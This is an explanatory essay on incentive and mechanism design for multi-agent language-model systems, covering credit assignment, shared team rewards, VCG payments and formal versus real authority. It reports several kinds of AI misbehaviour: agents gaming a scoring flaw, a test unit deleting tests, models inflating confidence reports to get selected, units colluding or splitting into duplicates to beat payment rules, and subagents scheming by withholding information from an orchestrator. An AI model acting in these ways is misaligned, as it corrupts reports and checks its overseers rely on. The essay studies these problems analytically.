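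Even with a well-chosen default, an agent learns only about changes it can make alone. Suppose the site would sell five more tickets per hundred attempts if the frontend and backend both switched to a new format for seat numbers, but would break if only one did. Whichever unit switched first would lose reward, under D_i as much as under G, so both would keep the old format until someone with authority over both ordered the switch.

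Developers also have to find out what would have happened without an agent's contribution. A formula gives the answer in the server example, but for a website someone would have to build the alternative version and measure its sales. The definition also holds the other agents' actions fixed, although in a task that lasts hours they would have noticed that an agent was missing and adapted. Developers could have a model estimate each agent's effect from the agents' own reports, but that would reward agents for appearing to contribute and so encourage the credit-claiming that Anderson predicts.

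Groves payments, which economists devised for people with private information, similarly make each party bear its effect on everyone else. Both methods start from G as someone has written it down. If G counts valid tickets but ignores customers who paid for a seat they didn't get, every unit can have a perfectly computed difference reward and still learn nothing about the rule the orchestrator forgot to include.

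### Years of work on credit assignment

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning long considered a plain team reward too weak a signal for an individual agent to learn from. They developed credit assignment methods, which estimate how much each agent contributed to a common result. Three of the best known date from 2018.

COMA, by Foerster and colleagues, trains a central model to predict the team's result. It then compares the predicted result of an agent's action with the average prediction over the actions the agent could have taken, much like the aristocrat utility. VDN, by Sunehag and colleagues, learns a separate value for each agent and requires these values to add up to the team's expected result. QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, allows more complicated combinations than a sum, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

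Researchers commonly compared such methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small video game battles in which each agent controls one soldier. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues tried a much simpler approach on these battles in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and let each agent learn from the team reward as if it were on its own. With little tuning, this matched or beat the best methods that estimate a joint value for the team. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found PPO competitive on StarCraft and three other benchmarks, including a football simulation and the cooperative card game Hanabi.

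The hundred servers may explain how a plain team reward can be enough. A noisy reward is slow to learn from, but it points in the right direction, and a computer can replay a simulated battle a great many times. The armies were also small. Neither condition obviously holds for teams of language models, which may work for hours on a single task.

### Training a whole organisation on one score

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried a team reward on language models in *Avalon-M1*. Their model, which the company General Reasoning presented in November 2026, has 120 billion parameters and works as an organisation of agents. One agent, the CEO, receives the task, decides which roles it needs and hires up to eight specialists. It can also fire them and choose their tools. The agents share files and a message board, and any agent can read the full record of any other. They all run on the same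 weights, so they differ only in what their context windows contain.

Points can arrive at different agents. In a betting task, for example, the winnings might come through the agent that places the bet, even if a colleague built the forecasting model. Under local rewards, the colleague would earn nothing. Zarov and colleagues instead add up everything that the organisation earns in a run:

R = Σₖ Σₜ r(k, t)

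where r(k, t) is the reward that agent k receives at token t (a token is a small piece of text), and the sums cover every token of every agent. For most tasks, the training method makes 16 attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's R with the average. The resulting number, the advantage, applies to every token that any agent wrote during that attempt. If it is positive, training makes all of those tokens more likely. A specialist that spent the whole run on a dead end gets the same credit as the colleague who solved the problem.

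There are small exceptions. An agent that makes a faulty tool call incurs a penalty on that turn, and an organisation loses some reward if it hires fewer specialists than it is allowed to.

A shared reward alone doesn't give agents a reason to divide the work, because one agent working slowly could earn the same total. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and counted only the reward the organisation had earned when time ran out. Many of the tasks give points for partial progress, such as the share of tests a program passes, so an organisation that works in parallel can earn more before the deadline.

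Zarov and colleagues dealt with the noise by averaging over many runs. By the end, each of the 200 training steps drew on about 14,400 runs. They say it isn't clear whether the method would work for collectives of hundreds of agents, where each agent's share of the result would be much smaller.

### What the training achieved

During training, the average score across 16 benchmarks and four organisation sizes rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. With up to eight specialists, the trained model beat its own single-agent mode on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. On olympiad-level mathematical proofs, it scored 39.0% as an organisation and 23.8% alone. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, it scored 37.0% and 21.4%. The organisation did worse than the single agent at coding, scoring 41.6% against 48.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command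 line.

Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when they used the same software. This suggests that organisations need training to be useful, although Zarov and colleagues concede that these models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

Most of the organisation's advantage came from doing more computation. When a single agent had to write as many tokens as the eight-specialist organisation before submitting an answer, it recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight agents working separately, with a ninth run of the model picking the best answer, came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed.

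These results show that agents can learn to work as a team without any estimate of who contributed what. They don't show that a shared reward is the best choice, because Zarov and colleagues didn't compare it with local or difference rewards. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks, with the same software and amount of compute, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the collective reward and how much any reinforcement learning on these tasks would have produced. Nemotron 3 Super started from the same base model, but it can't replace the missing single-agent run because NVIDIA trained it with different data and methods.

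A shared reward can also lead a whole team to exploit a flaw in the scoring. In one training task, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input earned three quarters as many points as the best honest attempt, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at that score. In those sessions, no agent put its own interest ahead of the team's. Zarov and colleagues made 305 corrections to the training tasks during the run to fix this and other faults.

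### Freezing the subagents, or paying them to collaborate

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot describes training only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training treats their outputs as part of the environment, like the results of a web search. Moonshot did this to avoid unstable training and the difficulty of assigning credit, since whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents worked correctly.

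Frozen subagents can't learn to pursue their own scores or to serve the system during this training. They keep whatever tendencies they got from earlier training and the orchestrator's instructions, and the orchestrator can only learn to divide the work in ways that suit them.

Its reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success of the whole task. Moonshot added r_parallel, a bonus for creating subagents, because an orchestrator in training tends to fall back on doing everything itself. Epoch AI had expected training to stop models from starting 50 agents for a simple task, but a bonus like r_parallel can teach them to do it, because an orchestrator can collect the bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully. Moonshot therefore added r_finish, which rewards subtasks that subagents complete. An orchestrator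 can exploit that term too, by assigning trivial subtasks that are easy to complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which left only r_perf.

DeepSeek's approach falls between these two. According to Zarov and colleagues, the training of its V4.1-Flash model adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness to the team's result. Whether the bonus helps depends on how DeepSeek measures collaboration. If DeepSeek counted messages, for instance, agents could earn the bonus by sending unnecessary ones. A method by Zhongyi Li and colleagues also revives the difference reward, estimating each language model's credit from how the team would have done without it.

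### Specialists that offer to help

Under a collective reward, an agent gains as much from a teammate's progress as from its own, so it has a reason to help. Zarov and colleagues looked at runs with at least two specialists and measured the share in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate in its reasoning. The share rose from 10% at the start of training to nearly 60% near the end. Late in training, for example, a specialist in a task about betting on American football looked in the shared files for a forecasting model and found none. It messaged the teammate building the model to ask about progress and offer help.

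Runs also grew longer during training, from 1.3 to 2.5 hours on average, which gave specialists more time to offer help. But if they had kept offering it at the original rate, the share would have risen only to about 18%, so the longer runs explain little of the increase. The measure counts plans and offers, so it doesn't show how often help arrived or did any good. Organisations changed in other ways, for instance by hiring more lead engineers, and an agent with a reviewing role may offer help because that is its job.

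This result is still encouraging for the ticket site. If all three units earned the same reward, the test unit would have a reason to tell the backend unit about a fault, and neither would lose anything by fixing the other's code.

### What happens when payoffs differ

During training, no agent had a payoff of its own, so helping never required a sacrifice. To find out how the agents behave when helping does require one, Zarov and colleagues put versions of the model from different stages of training into a series of games not used in training.

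In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment and decides how much to put into a common fund. The group does best if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its endowment. At step 50 of training, the agents gave about half of their endowments. This rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and returned to about half by step 200. From step 150 onwards, no one gave anything in the final round of 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

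The stag hunt tests trust more than generosity. Each of eight players chooses between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. A hare is worth 4 tokens whatever the others do, while a stag is worth more but takes at least six hunters. If everyone expects the others to hunt the stag, no one gains by switching to the hare, so selfishness alone doesn't make the hunt fail. Yet the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the average number of successful hunts in a three-round game fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

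Over this period, nearly all the agents cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their written reasoning, along with the risk that too few others would join the hunt. Their reasoning didn't become more selfish. Their caution was reasonable given how the others behaved, because the hunt now failed about half the time. But the other players were copies of the same model, so the agents were responding to the same caution in others that they showed themselves.

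A third game set two teams against each other. Each agent divided tokens among itself, its own team, attacks on the other team and a pool that benefited all eight players. At step 50, 56% of the tokens went into attacks. This fell to about 2% around steps 150 to 165 and settled at 10% to 12% near the end. The agents kept many of the tokens they no longer spent on attacks, and the share they kept rose from 20% to between 47% and 58%. They also gave more to their own team. The common pool never received more than 1%.

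| Game | Step 50 | Middle of training | Steps 180 to 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods without punishment: share given | About 50% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | Up to 53% |
| Public goods with punishment: share given | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Two teams: share spent on attacks | 56% | About 2% | 10–12% |
| Two teams: share given to the common pool | 1% at most | 1% at most | 1% at most |

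Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional under a shared reward, holding up where someone enforced it or where it brought a benefit within the game, and declining where it depended on trust. That fits the results of the public goods game and the stag hunt well. The agents evidently didn't become simply selfish, since in a fishing game they kept their catch close to the sustainable level at every stage of training, and the stock never collapsed. But a single agent trained on the same tasks might have grown just as cautious, and finding out would again require the missing run.

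The agents already neglected the common pool at step 50, so training didn't cause the neglect. They still neglected it after 200 steps of learning to work for a common result. One plausible reason is that this result was always that of a single organisation, so nothing in the reward favoured anyone outside it.

The same could happen inside a hierarchy. Suppose the frontend unit consisted of five agents and developers trained them on a shared score for page speed. Each agent would gain by helping the other four, and the unit would seem to work well together. It would still drop the checks on the order form, because a reward shared within one unit is still local relative to the whole ticket site.

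## What payment schemes can fix, and where colluding units defeat them

Charging the five frontend agents' unit for every order that went wrong would give them a reason to keep the checks on the order form. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Rauba and colleagues describe a mechanism as a decision rule, which selects an outcome based on what the agents report, and a transfer rule, which sets what each agent receives or pays. For a subagent, the transfer could be a reward in training, an allowance of computing time or points it is prompted to collect.

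### Two workers and one output

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies groups whose members choose how hard to work when only their total output is visible. Suppose two agents make efforts e₁ and e₂ and together produce e₁ + e₂. Each bears a cost of half the square of its own effort. The marginal output of effort is always 1, and its marginal cost equals the agent's current effort, so the best outcome is for both to work at 1. They then produce 2 at a total cost of 1, which leaves a surplus of 1.

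If the agents split the output equally, each keeps half of what its extra effort produces but bears all of the cost, so it stops at an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, total costs are 0.25 and the surplus is 0.75. Both would be better off if both worked harder, but neither gains by doing so alone. An unequal split is worse. At 80 to 20, one agent works harder, the other reduces its effort by the same amount, and the surplus drops to 0.66.

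A cleverer formula won't help if it always pays out exactly the whole output. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmström's result. Suppose both agents should be working at 1, but output is 1.9 instead of 2. One of them has cut its effort by 0.1 and saved 0.095 in effort costs, but nobody can tell which. To deter both, the formula has to cut each agent's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total, but total pay falls by only 0.1 because the formula pays out the whole output. With ten agents, the cuts would have to total at least 0.95 for the same shortfall.

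The problem disappears if some of the output can be withheld from the agents. For example, each agent could receive 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that works earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.5, and one that slackens gets nothing. (It is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing, since reaching 2 alone would cost an agent 2.) But after a shortfall, the two agents would be tempted to share out the 1.9 anyway, so someone else has to hold the output. Holmström concluded that a principal is useful for more than supervision, because it can run a scheme that doesn't balance the budget. He thought this gave firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships.

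Another solution is to measure several dimensions of the output separately, because the pattern of a shortfall then helps to show who caused it. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, an efficient scheme that balances the budget almost always exists if the number of dimensions is greater than the total number of choices the agents control divided by n − 1, where n is the number of agents. To meet this condition, ten agents with one choice each need two dimensions, and two such agents need three.

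Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that agents' dislike of risk can also be used to deter shirking, even when the contract pays out everything the team earns. Under his "massacre" contract, a bad result costs every agent but one its pay, and the one spared, chosen at random, receives the full amount. This would do little to deter a subagent trained to maximise its average reward, because the chance of being spared leaves that average unchanged.

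### When nobody has to share out the reward

A developer training two subagents can credit each with the full output, because a training reward is just a number and there is usually no fixed sum of money to divide. Each agent then gains 1 from every unit of effort it adds, and both choose an effort level of 1. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, noted that employees' payments don't need to add up to any set share of the result if they serve as "success indicators". The same reasoning applies to trained agents. For instance, Zarov and colleagues' collective reward isn't divided among the agents.

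Holmström's limit is therefore not a reason to avoid a shared training reward, although such a reward has other problems, such as noise. The limit applies again when units compete for a limited resource. If an orchestrator divides a fixed amount of computing time according to results, any time it gives one unit is unavailable to the others. The same applies if the subagents belong to different companies that split a fee.

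Helping the system may leave a unit worse off, even though a language model doesn't get tired. For instance, the orchestrator may charge the unit for the tokens it uses, or helping may take time from work that the unit's own score depends on.

### Strong rewards for the part that is easy to measure

Crediting agents in full doesn't help if the measure covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Critics prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers paid by results to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't capture.

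In the model that Holmström and Milgrom use to support the critics, an agent divides its attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one. It is willing to do a certain amount of work without reward, and will divide that time as the principal asks. Suppose the backend unit will work for ten hours on these terms, and the value of its work is the hours it spends on speed multiplied by the hours it spends on getting payments right. If the orchestrator rewards neither task, it can ask for five hours of each and get a value of 25. If it rewards speed, the unit may work for twelve hours, but it will spend all of them on speed, and the value will be zero.

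Holmström and Milgrom prove that in such a case, where the unmeasured task is essential and the two tasks compete fully for the agent's attention, a fixed wage is better than any constant rate of pay for the measured task. This is true even if the measure is perfectly accurate. When the tasks compete less fiercely, some reward can be worthwhile. For an agent that is indifferent to risk, the best rate is

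α = B₁ − k · B₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. Suppose speed is worth 3, correct payments are worth 5 and k is 0.4. The orchestrator should then offer a rate of 1, although speed is worth three times that. At a k of 0.6 it should offer nothing, and above that it should penalise work on speed. If working on speed makes it easier to get payments right, k is negative and the best rate is higher than 3.

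An agent may also be able to raise its score without doing useful work, as the test unit did when it deleted tests. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, treats this manipulation as a second task that the principal rewards by accident. Suppose real work and manipulation each add one point to the score per unit of effort, and each costs half the square of that effort. With a reward of 1 per point, the agent does one unit of each. The real work is worth 1 and the two activities together cost 1, so there is no surplus. Halving the reward halves both activities and leaves a surplus of 0.25.

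Holmström's example from business is the American bank Wells Fargo, which pushed its branch managers to sell existing customers more products and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties, and he considers the damage to its reputation far greater.

Strong incentives can work when the agent also bears the consequences of its work for the rest of the job. Holmström and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants that are almost identical except for who owns them. Franchisees, who own the restaurant's future earnings, keep at least 90% of sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no performance pay. A subagent that finishes its task and disappears is more like the manager, since a fault that shows up next month doesn't affect it.

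The case for weak rewards may be even stronger for language models than for people. A language model that has learned to follow instructions will work on a task without being rewarded for it, much like the agent in the economic model who works ten hours for a fixed wage. But training rewards also build skill, which the economic model leaves out. A backend unit that was never rewarded for writing fast code might try to write it when told to, but not be very good at it.

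Holmström and Milgrom also warn against rewarding individual projects when people spend part of their time on team work that is hard to credit to individuals, because people will shift their time to their own projects. For this reason, they expect payment by the piece to do particular harm in large hierarchies. On the ticket site, a bonus for each unit's own metric would discourage the test unit from spending an afternoon on the fault in the backend.

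### Charging a unit for what the others lose

Before he became an economist, Holmström worked for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. Headquarters sent him to collect data from the factories for a model to help divide investment money. The factories' staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. An orchestrator has the same problem when it asks its units how much computing time they need, since a unit that exaggerates gets more.

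Groves found a payment that removes the reason to exaggerate. In his model, a head allocates resources among several partly independent subunits, based on reports about their own situations, which they know more about than the head does. Each subunit keeps its own result and also receives what the head expects all the other subunits to earn, based on the reports, minus a fixed charge. Its total is then the expected result of the whole organisation minus that charge. If a subunit takes more than it should, its payment falls by as much as the others lose, and the head doesn't have to know which reports are true.

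The most widely studied form is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, named after the three economists who developed it. As Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, set it out, the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each participant i

pᵢ = (the most the others could have had without i) − (what the others have now)

with both amounts calculated from the reports. The charge resembles the part that a difference reward subtracts, except that the auctioneer plans afresh for the case without i and doesn't hold the others' actions fixed.

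Suppose the orchestrator has two slots on a test server. Unit A has to run two programs together, so it values the pair at 10 and a single slot at nothing. Units B and C value one slot each at 4. If all three report honestly, A gets both slots, because its 10 is more than their combined 8. Without A, B and C would have received slots worth 8 in total, so A pays 8 and gains 2.

A's report affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If it reported 100, it would still pay 8. If it reported 7, it would lose the slots and its gain of 2. If the pair were worth only 6 to A, it could win by exaggerating, but it would still pay 8. Ausubel and Milgrom prove in general that, whatever the others report, no participant acting alone can do better than by telling the truth.

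### How two losing units can win together

Now suppose B and C agree to report 10 each. Their reports add up to 20, so each gets a slot. To set B's charge, the orchestrator calculates how much value the others lose because B is present. Without B, they could have had 10, either by giving the pair to A or by giving one slot to C. With B, they still seem to have 10, because C reports that its slot is worth that much. The others therefore seem to lose nothing, so B pays nothing. By the same calculation, C pays nothing either.

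| Reports by B and C | Who gets the slots | B pays | C pays | B's gain | C's gain | True value to the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 and 4 | B and C | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 and 10 | B and C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If B exaggerates alone, it pays 6 for a slot worth 4. If B and C both exaggerate, each makes the other's slot free. Neither can then gain by going back to the truth, so they need no side payments to keep the deal going, though other coalitions do need something to hold them together. The system loses 2, because slots worth 10 to A have gone to units that together value them at 8.

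Ausubel and Milgrom's example has the same structure, but with radio licences worth billions of dollars instead of slots. They also show that a single bidder can do the same by entering the auction under two names. This may be a bigger problem for software than for telephone companies. A subagent that can create other subagents could register two of them and have each report 10, so the orchestrator needs to know which units belong together.

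The trick works because A has no use for a single slot. Suppose A valued each slot at 5, with the pair still worth 10. If B and C both reported 10, the best allocation without B would give one slot to C and the other to A, for a total of 15. B would therefore pay 5 for a slot worth 4, and so would C. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders can never profit in this way if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes the bidder want less of another. If even one bidder needs a package, the trick works again for some values of the other bidders. Agents that divide a task often need packages. For example, a test that spans frontend and backend needs both parts at the same time.

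VCG is hard to repair by adjusting the charges. Under fairly weak assumptions, it is the only mechanism of its type that always makes honest reporting the best strategy, always picks the most valuable allocation, and neither charges nor pays the losers. A designer who wants protection against coalitions has to give up at least one of these properties.

Another objection to VCG, its low revenue, matters less inside an AI system, because an orchestrator that charges its units in points doesn't need the income. Ausubel and Milgrom think low revenue alone rules VCG out for most practical uses, since the seller in their example gets nothing for two valuable licences. Limited budgets are a more serious concern, because honest bidding may no longer be the best strategy for a bidder whose budget is too small to bid its full value. A unit with a fixed allowance of tokens could easily be in that position.

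### What language models report when the report decides who is chosen

These proofs assume agents that work out what is best for them and do it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to such incentives. Six agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models each proposed an answer to a web search and stated how confident they were that it was relevant. A coordinator passed on the two answers with the highest confidence. The researchers kept each answer and its evidence fixed and asked the same model to state its confidence again under different payoffs.

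When agents were paid only if they were chosen, they stated confidence that was on average 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they were neutrally asked to restate it. Of the agents for which exaggerating could determine whether they were chosen, 95.8% raised their stated confidence past the cutoff.

A common remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest average reward for stating its real belief. The Brier score, one such rule, deducts the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was relevant and 0 if it wasn't. It reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed the cutoff, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is too small to prevent this. If an agent's real belief is 0.60 and the cutoff is 0.65, reporting 0.66 lowers its average score by only 0.0036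 (0.06 squared), so lying is worthwhile if being chosen brings any larger benefit.

Zhou and colleagues' mechanism takes back the benefit of being chosen, adds a VCG charge, and pays for accuracy and useful answers according to random audits. They compared it with a scheme that takes back the benefit and pays for accuracy but has no VCG charge. In this test, the agents could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, but they chose the report themselves.

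| Scheme, with the payoff tool | Average distance from original confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Searches where the coordinator chose as it would have from the original confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Benefit taken back, Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Benefit taken back, Brier score, VCG charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Taking back the benefit evidently produced most of the effect, and the VCG charge added little. The charge helped more in simulations where a program chose the reports and made small errors in calculating its payoffs, reducing the share of wrong selections from 18.6% to 11.2%. It also helped when the coordinator's estimate of the benefit of being chosen was off by 5%, but the coordinator still made the right selection in under half of the cases. An orchestrator seldom knows what a slot is worth to a unit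 to within 5%.

The experiment shows that these models exaggerate when doing so benefits them and mostly stop when a tool shows them that it doesn't. It's weaker evidence that they would understand a VCG charge without the tool. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether an agent that values an item at 90 bids 90 in an auction where the next highest value is 65. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether models report their preferences truthfully to systems that assign workers to jobs or pupils to schools.

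More basically, a language model may not have one fixed set of values to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a theorem that under any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honesty the wrong choice for at least one agent, because the agents' preferences depend on their prompts. Ausubel and Milgrom's proof still holds for any agent whose values stay the same from its report to the outcome. The problem arises when a unit reports under one prompt and uses what it wins under another, which could happen if the marketing manager messages the frontend unit in between.

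Auditing reports afterwards, as Zhou and colleagues do, might also catch units B and C if the units can't bribe the auditor. But the payments in the Zhou mechanism guarantee honesty only for an agent that takes the other agents' reports as given. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

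## Private information and the right to decide

In the auction for test slots, the orchestrator relied on its units' reports because it had no other way to find out what a slot was worth to them. An orchestrator with all of its units' information could ignore the reports and allocate the slots itself.

### What an orchestrator can't see

Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why the orchestrator lacks information that its subagents have. The most important is the context window. Whatever a subagent reads stays in its own window unless the subagent passes it on. If the backend unit reads 200 pages of a payment provider's manual and reports only that the provider allows refunds, the orchestrator won't have the information about an exception on page 140.

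The orchestrator also can't inspect the policy that turned those pages into a report, because even someone who can read all of a model's weights usually can't tell what the weights compute together. Finally, a subagent may show little or none of its reasoning, and an explanation it writes afterwards may not match how it reached its decision.

Rauba and colleagues argue against having an orchestrator read everything its subagents have read and written, because its context window is also limited, models lose track of information in long texts, and it would be redoing the work it had delegated. They expect an orchestrator to have even more trouble learning what its subagents know if models come to reason in internal numerical states instead of words, because they know of no way for one language model to interpret another's internal calculations.

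An orchestrator doesn't have the text its subagents work with. It can't inspect their weights either, but that isn't unique to hierarchies, since it can't inspect its own. If it runs on the same model as its subagents, it may even predict fairly well what they would do with a given text.

### Whether subagents need goals of their own

Private information does no harm if a subagent reports it honestly and wants what the orchestrator wants. The argument made by Rauba and colleagues therefore also depends on their claim that subagents can develop goals of their own. They argue that scheming is a rational response for a subagent that has such a goal, holds private information and knows how it is overseen. They define scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a conflicting goal. They count an agent that secretly works against its principal now as moral hazard, and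 one that behaves well to earn trust it will later abuse as adverse selection.

Most of the evidence they cite comes from models that were dealing with people, and they call their extension to language models as principals "forward-looking". Misdescribing a database would do little to help a backend unit survive if the unit stops running when its task is done.

The argument also works without such goals, as long as a local objective differs from G. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the models that overstated their confidence were responding to an incentive the researchers had openly given them.

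A developer can rewrite a prompt or change a reward that gives a subagent a narrow interest, but would first have to discover a goal that training had produced by accident.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). An orchestrator that may reject any proposal has formal authority. But if it knows too little to judge a proposal, and the unit's proposals are better on average than doing nothing, its best choice is to approve, which leaves the unit with real authority. The reviewers who ran the existing tests and approved their colleagues' tickets had given up real authority in much the same way.

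A simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much the right to decide is worth. Let the best option for the system be worth 100, and let the unit's favourite option be worth 60 to the system on average. The orchestrator finds out what the options are worth with probability E, and the unit does so with probability e. If only one of them knows, the other accepts its suggestion. The expected value to the system, before the cost of investigating, is

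orchestrator decides: 100E + 60(1 − E)e

unit decides: 60e + 100(1 − e)E

If the orchestrator has a 0.2 chance of knowing the options (E) and the unit has a 0.9 chance (e), the system gets 63.2 on average when the orchestrator has formal authority and 56 when the unit does. Even with formal authority, the orchestrator picks the option itself only 20% of the time and approves the unit's favourite 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act. Who has formal authority changes the outcome only when both know the options, which happens 18% of the time. In those cases, the system gets 40 more if the orchestrator decides.

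Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal gives up the right to decide mainly to encourage initiative. People who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good options, so handing over the decision raises e. Delegation also saves the principal's attention and makes a job more appealing to people who could turn it down.

Only the saving of attention clearly carries over to language models. A subagent can't turn down its job, and if told to investigate, it will probably do so even if the orchestrator has the last word. Training could change this by rewarding a subagent only when the orchestrator accepts its proposal, because frequent rejections would then make investigating less rewarding. But if e stays the same, the orchestrator's only drawback in this model from keeping the right to decide is the effort of using it.

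The principal can investigate only so much, so real authority moves to the units as their number grows. An orchestrator that can study 12 proposals before its context fills up has full control over three units that make four proposals each. With 30 such units, it can judge only a tenth of the proposals. Urgent decisions have the same effect because they leave the principal less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should overload its managers somewhat, since a busy manager can credibly promise not to interfere. This reason for overload applies only where interference reduces initiative.

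An orchestrator's formal authority can also make units less willing to share information. Suppose a unit has information that would help the orchestrator investigate. If the orchestrator then picks the option it prefers, the unit gets a fraction β of what it would have got from its own preferred option. Aghion and Tirole show that the unit gains by sharing only if β is greater than e, the probability that the unit knows the options itself. A unit with a β of 0.5 and an e of 0.9 therefore does better by withholding the information. In the same model, a unit with the right to decide never loses by sharing, because the orchestrator can't use the information to overrule it.

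A compromise is to let a unit start work without approval and let the orchestrator stop it later. Stopping the unit causes some disruption, so the orchestrator steps in only when it expects the work to do more damage than that. In a code repository, a change is easy to undo at first, but it becomes hard to undo once other units have built on it.

### Asking a biased unit or letting it decide

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much of the computing budget to give the backend unit. Let θ be the share the unit needs. The unit knows θ, but the orchestrator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the unit receives a share y, the orchestrator's loss is (y − θ)². The unit would like θ + b, where b is its bias, perhaps because extra computing time improves its own measure. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) uses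 this example to compare ways of dividing authority.

If the unit decides, it always takes θ + b, and the orchestrator loses b². With a bias of 0.1, that is 0.01.

The orchestrator can instead ask the unit for a report and then decide. If the orchestrator believed exact figures, a unit that needed 0.30 would report 0.40. An orchestrator that expected this would subtract 0.10, so the unit would add more, and exact figures would soon convey no information. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a unit in this position can credibly report only a range.

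With a bias of 0.1, the most it can reveal is whether θ is below or above 0.3. The orchestrator responds with the middle of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A unit that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which it reports. If it needs less, it prefers the low report, and if it needs more, it prefers the high one. Honesty is therefore in its interest. But the orchestrator still doesn't know where in the range θ lies, and its average loss is

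(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

or three times the loss from letting the unit decide. The vagueness hurts the unit just as much. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that with losses of this kind, both parties prefer more informative reports, whatever the bias. The unit would gain on average if it could bind itself to tell the truth.

In this example, delegation is better whenever the unit can credibly report anything. If its reports distinguish N ranges, the orchestrator's loss from deciding itself is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which exceeds the delegation loss of b² for any N of 2 or more. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no report is credible, so an orchestrator that keeps the decision always grants 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation is still better as long as b² is below 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.289. At a bias of 0.3, delegation loses 0.09, so the orchestrator does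 slightly better by deciding without a report.

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds more generally that a principal should delegate unless its conflict of interest with the agent is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict is extreme. This goes against the intuition that an orchestrator loses nothing by keeping a veto.

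A limit set in advance works better than a veto in the budget example. The best limit here lets the unit take any share up to 1 − b.

| Bias | Unit decides freely | Unit decides up to a cap | Orchestrator decides after a report | Orchestrator decides without a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | No credible report | 0.083 |

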